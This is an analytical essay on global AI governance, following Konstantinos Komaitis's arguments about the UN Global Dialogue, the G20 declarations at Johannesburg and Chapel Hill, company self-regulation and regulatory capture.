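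MCP may be going the same way. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that Anthropic's official software kits pass certain commands to a computer's operating system without checking them. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in the protocol and developers who build on it must add their own safeguards. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of that type from launching until its developers updated it.

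Both the internet and AI have standards for connection and standards for protection. Companies adopt connection standards because they lose customers without them, but they tend not to adopt protection standards until there is a free tool, a change of default or a legal requirement. AI governance is harder than internet governance because much more of it concerns protection.

Alejandro Pisanty, another participant in the 2025 session, asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to limit themselves. He recalled that domain name companies had joined engineers and civil society partly because they feared that the US government would otherwise impose strong competition rules. There are signs of a similar shift in AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test the most advanced models before release,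 and cybersecurity fears had twice that summer led the US administration to improvise rules, although it favours deregulation. AI executives also offered the G7 a plan to set standards jointly. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. A company that welcomes testing while regulators are watching may still skip it when a rival is about to release a better model.

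### Little history and unequal compute

AI governance also lacks the long institutional history behind internet governance, according to participants in a workshop in Geneva on 8 December 2025. The Global Network Initiative, the Atlantic Council and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi held the workshop for officials, human rights experts and campaigners. Komaitis and Elonnai Hickok, the Global Network Initiative's managing director, reported the participants' view in *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* (2025). The internet's multistakeholder model took decades to emerge and still struggles with inequalities of power. People are building institutions to govern AI while the technology spreads and investors invest heavily in it.

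The pace of adoption supports them. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months after the protocol's launch. The internet took roughly two decades to connect a comparable number of computers, and the IETF developed during that time among people who mostly knew one another. AI governance can use the IETF and other existing bodies, but none of them has had long to adapt.

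Komaitis and Hickok add that many governments, especially those with little compute or technical expertise, struggle to take part meaningfully. They write that without fair access to compute, research funding and infrastructure, countries can't influence AI governance to reflect their own priorities. At the UN Dialogue the following July, Komaitis heard many representatives of developing countries argue that governance can't be separated from compute, skills and economic opportunity. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* notes that the meeting's official summary also called for building countries' capacity to develop and govern AI as well as use it.

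A country may not need its own compute to help write AI rules, since a government can ban a use of AI, or demand an appeal against automated decisions, without owning any chips. Without them, though, it has more difficulty checking what companies tell it. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants at a Geneva meeting on 8 July 2026 heard that safeguards on AI models are much easier to break in languages with little training data, and that standard tests miss this. A ministry that can't run tests in its own language has to rely on foreign companies or institutes, and may not learn of the problem until someone has exploited it.

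Testing an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one, so a country could become a better-informed participant in AI governance without matching the largest companies' compute. *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) suggests shared regional compute hubs, small open-weight models that work on slow networks, and training for judges and officials. These would help governments check and adapt AI, but would give a country little leverage over a developer that doesn't need its market, chips or permission.

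### Does a shared aim have to come first?

Komaitis warns that until the world finds a common aim for AI, every new UN dialogue or declaration risks becoming one more way of managing disagreement. He seems to think the aim has to come before the institutions. But the article also quotes Hickok, who agrees that the lack of shared objectives has held AI governance back and offers a process for finding some. The Global Network Initiative and the Delhi centre launched this process, called Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI), in 2025. It is meant to build a shared vision from the bottom up, starting with the priorities of people in different regions.

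Hickok and colleagues already have a starting point in international human rights law, which they call a "universal normative baseline". It can set limits on what governments and companies do to people with AI, but it gives much less guidance on whether to speed AI up or slow it down, one of the questions Komaitis wants answered.

MAP-AI then set up three working groups, on safe and trusted AI, global governance, and infrastructure. Volunteers from government, industry, civil society and universities were to meet monthly from October 2026 to June 2027 and draft proposals for the next UN Dialogue and a summit in Geneva. Komaitis co-leads the first group, according to Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (2026), so MAP-AI is not an independent test of their argument. It does show that he isn't waiting for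 a shared aim before building something.

There is some support for working in this order. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that lasting cooperation often begins locally and grows through overlapping coalitions as trust builds, and that compatible procedures are a more realistic goal than uniform rules. Cihon points to the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a framework agreement that led to the enforceable Montreal Protocol. The states that signed the convention already agreed that the ozone layer needed protecting, but not on what to ban. They started with a rough aim, and the institution helped make it more specific.

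MAP-AI has a rough aim of that kind, but its members chose to join a human rights project. Komaitis most wants agreement from the United States and China, which did not choose to join one.

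## Komaitis's case against leaving AI to governments or companies alone

Komaitis objects to leaving AI rules entirely to governments, even though their power to pass and enforce laws gives them a more obvious claim than companies to make those rules. His objection began as an argument about the internet and has changed a good deal since 2023.

### From alarm about the UN to taking part in it

In March 2023 the UN was preparing the Global Digital Compact, a single agreement on internet access, data protection, human rights, content moderation and AI regulation. UN agencies already had projects on several of these subjects, and Komaitis wondered whether the goal was a centralised system with the UN at the top. Komaitis expected such a system to have few checks and balances and to give engineers, academics, businesses and civil society less room to take part. Komaitis also expected states to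 take far too long to agree, citing the treaty to protect international waters, which took two decades.

Some evidence supported the first of these fears. Cuba, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, had told a UN consultation that the Compact "should remain a Member State driven process throughout". Komaitis thought the talks might still help by waking up an internet community that had grown complacent, but only if the UN committed to inclusive negotiations.

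States adopted the Compact in September 2024. Komaitis later described global internet governance negotiations as "convoluted" and "out of reach", according to DFRLab. But the feared UN takeover has not happened. The Compact set up two AI bodies, a scientific panel and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum that adopts no binding resolutions. Komaitis was right that the UN would become more central, but it has gained very little power so far.

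By April 2025 Komaitis was more worried about a government withdrawing. The UN commission on science and technology that oversees the follow-up to WSIS had always agreed its yearly WSIS resolution by consensus. That month the United States called for a vote because the text referred to climate change, gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. It lost 33 to 1. In the Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future*, Komaitis argued that this gave China an opportunity. Many developing countries care about multistakeholder governance only if it helps them develop, and some already saw it as a form of Western dominance. The US had now confirmed their suspicions, while China was paying to support the Sustainable Development Goals.

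The vote is good evidence that the United States was isolated, but much weaker evidence that China gained control of anything. The American delegates objected to the development language and said they wanted to protect the multistakeholder model, which the UN's December review then preserved.

In June, Komaitis (2025) accepted in *Muddling Through Uncertain Waters* that the UN had become "a de facto space for meaningful discussions about the Internet's future". The paper argued that democracies therefore had to engage, or China and Russia would shape the rules without them. The Atlantic Council's *As the US retreats from internet governance, Europe must step up* urged the European Union to appoint a digital envoy, pay for training and infrastructure in the Global South, and defend multistakeholder governance abroad.

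This is a change of tactics more than of principle. Komaitis still wants states to share decisions, but now wants democracies to argue for that inside the UN. Komaitis doesn't discuss a drawback of this advice, which is that every capable delegation that attends makes the UN look more like the natural place for states to settle these questions. Staying away is probably worse, because other states can go ahead without the absent one, as the 33 to 1 vote showed.

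### Consultation and collaboration in Geneva

A week before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, proposed a modest test for the meeting, which was whether governments would remain willing to talk to one another about AI. Komaitis recalled that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985 without reaching a grand agreement, but still made later talks easier to imagine. Komaitis also warned delegates against avoiding security, letting it take over the meeting, or treating the Global South as territory for the United States and China to compete over.

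Komaitis argued that security belonged on the agenda, citing a recent American export control order that had forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline worldwide. The order also illustrates how one government acting alone can affect people in other countries. A hospital in Kenya that relied on one of those models would have lost access to it, and the Kenyan government would have had no say.

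Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, technology companies, academics, engineers and civil society groups took part. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe months of online, in-person and written consultations beforehand. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other type of participant. The organisers also asked people how to structure the Dialogue and what it could add to existing efforts. In Geneva, the new scientific panel presented a preliminary report and warned that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

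Komaitis still complained that the UN had confused consultation with collaboration. Consultation means asking people for their views while keeping the decision, whereas collaboration means giving them a share of the responsibility. Komaitis adds that collaboration has to be "institutional", so that it lasts beyond one meeting. By these definitions Geneva was a consultation, because almost anyone could send a suggestion but governments controlled what happened to it. Aneja and Gupta thought it unclear how far the organisers would use the suggestions they received. Komaitis also noticed that corporate monopolies, job losses, mass surveillance and military uses of AI got relatively little attention.

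The criticism is fair, though it needs some adjusting because the meeting made no binding decisions, so governments had few decisions to share. But they kept control of the agenda and the official summary, which matters because a subject that never gets onto the agenda can't become part of a later agreement.

Komaitis's distinction also leaves out a middle position, such as ICANN's, where the board must give reasons when it departs from governments' advice. If the Dialogue's co-chairs had to publish their reasons for leaving out a proposal, they would still only be consulting people, but they would find it harder to ignore them.

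By Komaitis's own test, the Dialogue passed with one large reservation. He says the Americans and Chinese were "technically in the room" but reluctant to commit to anything. Aneja and Gupta go further, describing the United States as absent, either outside the Dialogue or on its edges. Komaitis also quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS, who says some major AI developers stayed away too.

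The government AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, which the UN did not run, showed the same gap between speaking and deciding. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that organisers increasingly invited civil society to speak but largely excluded it from setting agendas and making decisions. Civil society had little presence at Bletchley. Paris had working groups, whose influence varied, and a steering committee with outside members, but restricted entry to the main summit. India's summit was the most open, with working groups, accredited civil society sessions and admission for the general public, yet it kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke.

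They campaign for wider participation and organised an event for more than 400 people alongside the Delhi summit, so they know the process at first hand but have a stake in the answer. They describe procedures but do not measure influence, for instance by tracing which proposals reached a declaration. Their account still bears on Komaitis's 2023 argument, because the trouble he expected from the UN seems to arise wherever a government is the host. National governments ran these summits without a permanent secretariat or common rules, and outsiders had no more power there than in Geneva.

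### Johannesburg and Chapel Hill

Komaitis has been less strict about procedure when states produced a text that Komaitis liked. In November 2025 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted a declaration at a Johannesburg summit that the United States did not attend. In the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, Komaitis praised the declaration for tying AI to development, fair access and trustworthy handling of data, and called it "a Global South diplomatic triumph". Governments negotiated the declaration, and Komaitis does not ask whether anyone else shared in the decisions.

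Komaitis seems to have judged the Johannesburg declaration by its content but the Geneva Dialogue by its procedure. The declaration can be defended using his account of the internet, in which engineers wrote standards, companies built services and governments set high-level policy, so declaring broad aims is part of the governments' role. The chair of a G20 task force on AI had also backed "multi-stakeholder and multilateral cooperation" that year, in the G20's *Chair's Statement*. But the Geneva Dialogue was also about broad aims, so the argument about governments' role would excuse it too.

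In the Johannesburg article, Komaitis also warned that the United States risked becoming "a rule-taker rather than a rule-maker" if other countries agreed on a vision for AI without it. He argued that norms are "sticky" once set and rarely change for a latecomer.

Nine months later the latecomer was the host. According to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), American officials wanted the G20 to create no new institutions for governing AI. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September and created none. They agreed by consensus on the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), under which governments should:

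- apply existing laws to new technologies where they can, and write new rules only to fill gaps;
- consider what people lose when regulation delays a technology;
- cooperate with one another voluntarily.

The ministers also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They kept some older terms, such as "human-centric" and "trustworthy", and acknowledged the G20's earlier AI principles, but their text differed markedly from the Johannesburg one.

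That counts against the forecast, and even more against the claim that norms are sticky. Komaitis could reply that the warning applied only if the United States stayed away, and that they had urged it to use its turn as host to return. It did return. Komaitis had hoped it would build on the Johannesburg framework, but it got a text much closer to its own views. Neither text is binding, and the G20's leaders have yet to meet in Miami this December.

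The United States looks more like a rule-taker in Europe, where American companies have to obey EU law whether or not the US government approves. They comply because the EU has a large market and can fine them, not because of the Johannesburg declaration.

### What Washington and Beijing have in their favour

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, has rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, as the CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports. A serious argument for this position is that an institution built now would be designed around a technology that nobody understands well and might be slow to correct once the technology changed, as The Next Web points out.

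The American position has some support from Komaitis, who complained in 2023 that the UN was too slow and whose 2026 proposal for a network of institutions also rejects a single overseer. But Washington wants each state to make its own policy, whereas Komaitis wants states to work through shared institutions in which other people also have power. The American position is weakest when one country's decision affects everyone, as with the order that took Anthropic's models offline. It also suits the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers and so has less to gain from outside oversight.

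Komaitis's view of American policy has become more pessimistic. In July 2025, the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* described the United States as betting on "openness, markets, and liberal norms" against China's state control. In January 2026, the US government withdrew from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments that defends human rights on the internet. In *Trump Ends America’s Leadership on Internet Freedom*, Komaitis (2026) expected the coalition to survive with less reach and concluded that internet freedom was no longer a pillar of American foreign policy.

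China wants governments to lead, through the UN. At Chapel Hill, its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards, with a role for industry, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Chinese officials also say that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". This argument has real force because a small country has a seat at the UN by right, while a small campaign group has to find the money and staff to attend an open forum, which a large company can easily afford.

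Komaitis answers that China uses the word "sovereignty" to promote state control while presenting itself as the voice of the Global South. This reply works well against authoritarian states, because a government that jails its critics will not represent them in Geneva. It works less well against elected governments, which can reasonably claim to represent more people than any campaign group does. For those, he has to rely on the argument that governments don't know enough, and in particular that civil society often spots harms long before officials are ready to deal with them.

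### Company promises and binding law

Komaitis has been more consistent about companies. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, he dismissed the AI industry's self-regulation as "a patchwork of high level commitments rather than binding rules". By September 2026 the Act was in force, with duties that apply in stages, and the EU was enforcing its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, against ChatGPT. His complaint is therefore out of date in Europe, but it still applies to much of the world. The G20 ministers encouraged further self-regulation at Chapel Hill when they recommended "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led standards".

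By 2026 Komaitis had a stronger argument against self-regulation, based on the power of large technology companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon build AI and also run much of the cloud computing, search, app stores and social media through which people reach it. He argues that whoever controls both AI and these services decides how questions are framed and which answers people see, so self-regulation can't be enough.

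If one of these companies promised to let users switch off AI answers and then quietly broke the promise, some customers would leave in a competitive market. But an office that keeps its email, documents and calendars with that company would probably put up with it, and the company knows this.

The list of companies is a little dated, since OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers without owning a search engine or social network. They still depend on large cloud providers, so their success changes who has power over AI models more than who owns the infrastructure.

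On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a more ambitious kind of self-regulation. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI labs to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

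A limit of this kind would improve on the 2023 commitments because it would be easier to check. Nobody can say exactly when a company has broken a promise to be responsible, but outsiders with a good measure and access to a company's models could tell if it exceeded an agreed limit. The labs are also the first to know what their models can do, and they could act before any legislature.

But a lab would still be tempted to break the limit when a rival pulled ahead, so labs need a way to check each other, and somebody has to punish cheating. Companies would struggle to arrange this among themselves because they guard the details of their models from one another, and competition law often restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so governments would have to get involved fairly soon.

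Komaitis's general objection would also apply to the proposal. Everyone should have a say in how far machines are allowed to surpass people, and if the labs alone chose the limit, everyone else would have to live with their choice. The proposal makes more sense as a first offer, after which governments and the public would help choose the limits and check compliance.

### When companies dominate the shared bodies

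Including everyone in governance does not necessarily weaken companies. In *Shared responsibility, unequal power*, Papaevangelou, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) mapped who does what under four EU laws, including the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. They compared the participants' legal powers, resources and connections across eight tasks, from setting agendas to enforcement, then examined the bodies that write technical standards in detail. They concluded that multistakeholder governance often ignores differences in material power, and so favours industry and technical experts over groups that represent the public.

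This objection is more damaging than the usual one that such forums only produce talk, because it concerns arrangements backed by binding law. Legislators may require an AI system to be safe and leave much of the detail to a standards body. A large company can send specialists to every meeting for years, while a patients' group might manage to send one volunteer. The company then greatly influences what "safe" means in practice, and the result carries the authority of law.

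Papaevangelou and colleagues want the EU to reduce the regulatory power of private companies and strengthen bodies that serve the public interest. Komaitis would probably accept stronger public-interest bodies, since Komaitis supports public funding for alternatives to corporate AI. Reducing companies' power would be harder for Komaitis to accept, because a body that deliberately limits what companies may decide departs somewhat from treating all stakeholders as "co-governors", Komaitis's word for what Geneva lacked. The study covers only the EU and does not show that governments would do better alone.

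Other research gives reason to doubt that they would. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), used academic literature and media reports to identify 27 ways in which companies bend regulation to their interests. The most common involved shaping how people talk about AI, and evading or contesting laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. The main justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest requires speed. Birhane and colleagues describe governments as partners in this, which makes it harder to treat states and companies as separate dangers that balance each other. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were due to attend the Chapel Hill meeting in person, with Elon Musk joining by video. Their attendance wouldn't prove that they influenced the text, but few campaign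 groups get that kind of access to G20 ministers.

### Why would the powerful share decisions?

Komaitis's main argument to Washington is that it will lose influence if it stays away. That argument is weaker after Chapel Hill, because American officials can point to a meeting where they kept their position and got a consensus. It is also only a reason to attend, since a government can send a large delegation to every UN meeting and still refuse to share decisions with anyone outside government.

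Komaitis relies on law to deal with companies. A legislature can require a company to admit auditors, or to give people a hearing, as a condition of selling in its territory. This works better for the EU than for a small country. Relying on law also leaves governments to decide who gets a share of power, which Komaitis set out to avoid.

They offer China no reason to change its position. Its government prefers the UN because states make the decisions there, and Komaitis's remedy is for democracies to oppose China more effectively. After Geneva, they named "political unwillingness" as the obstacle, which is accurate but doesn't explain how to overcome it.

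Aneja and Gupta come closer to an answer. They want the Dialogue to give governments, regulators and campaigners practical tools, such as disclosure requirements, incident reporting and public purchasing standards. A health ministry choosing between AI suppliers can demand test results from each, and let patients' groups help choose the tests, without the US government's consent. A supplier that wants the contract has a reason to agree, as registries do with ICANN. But the ministry could not influence a military project this way.
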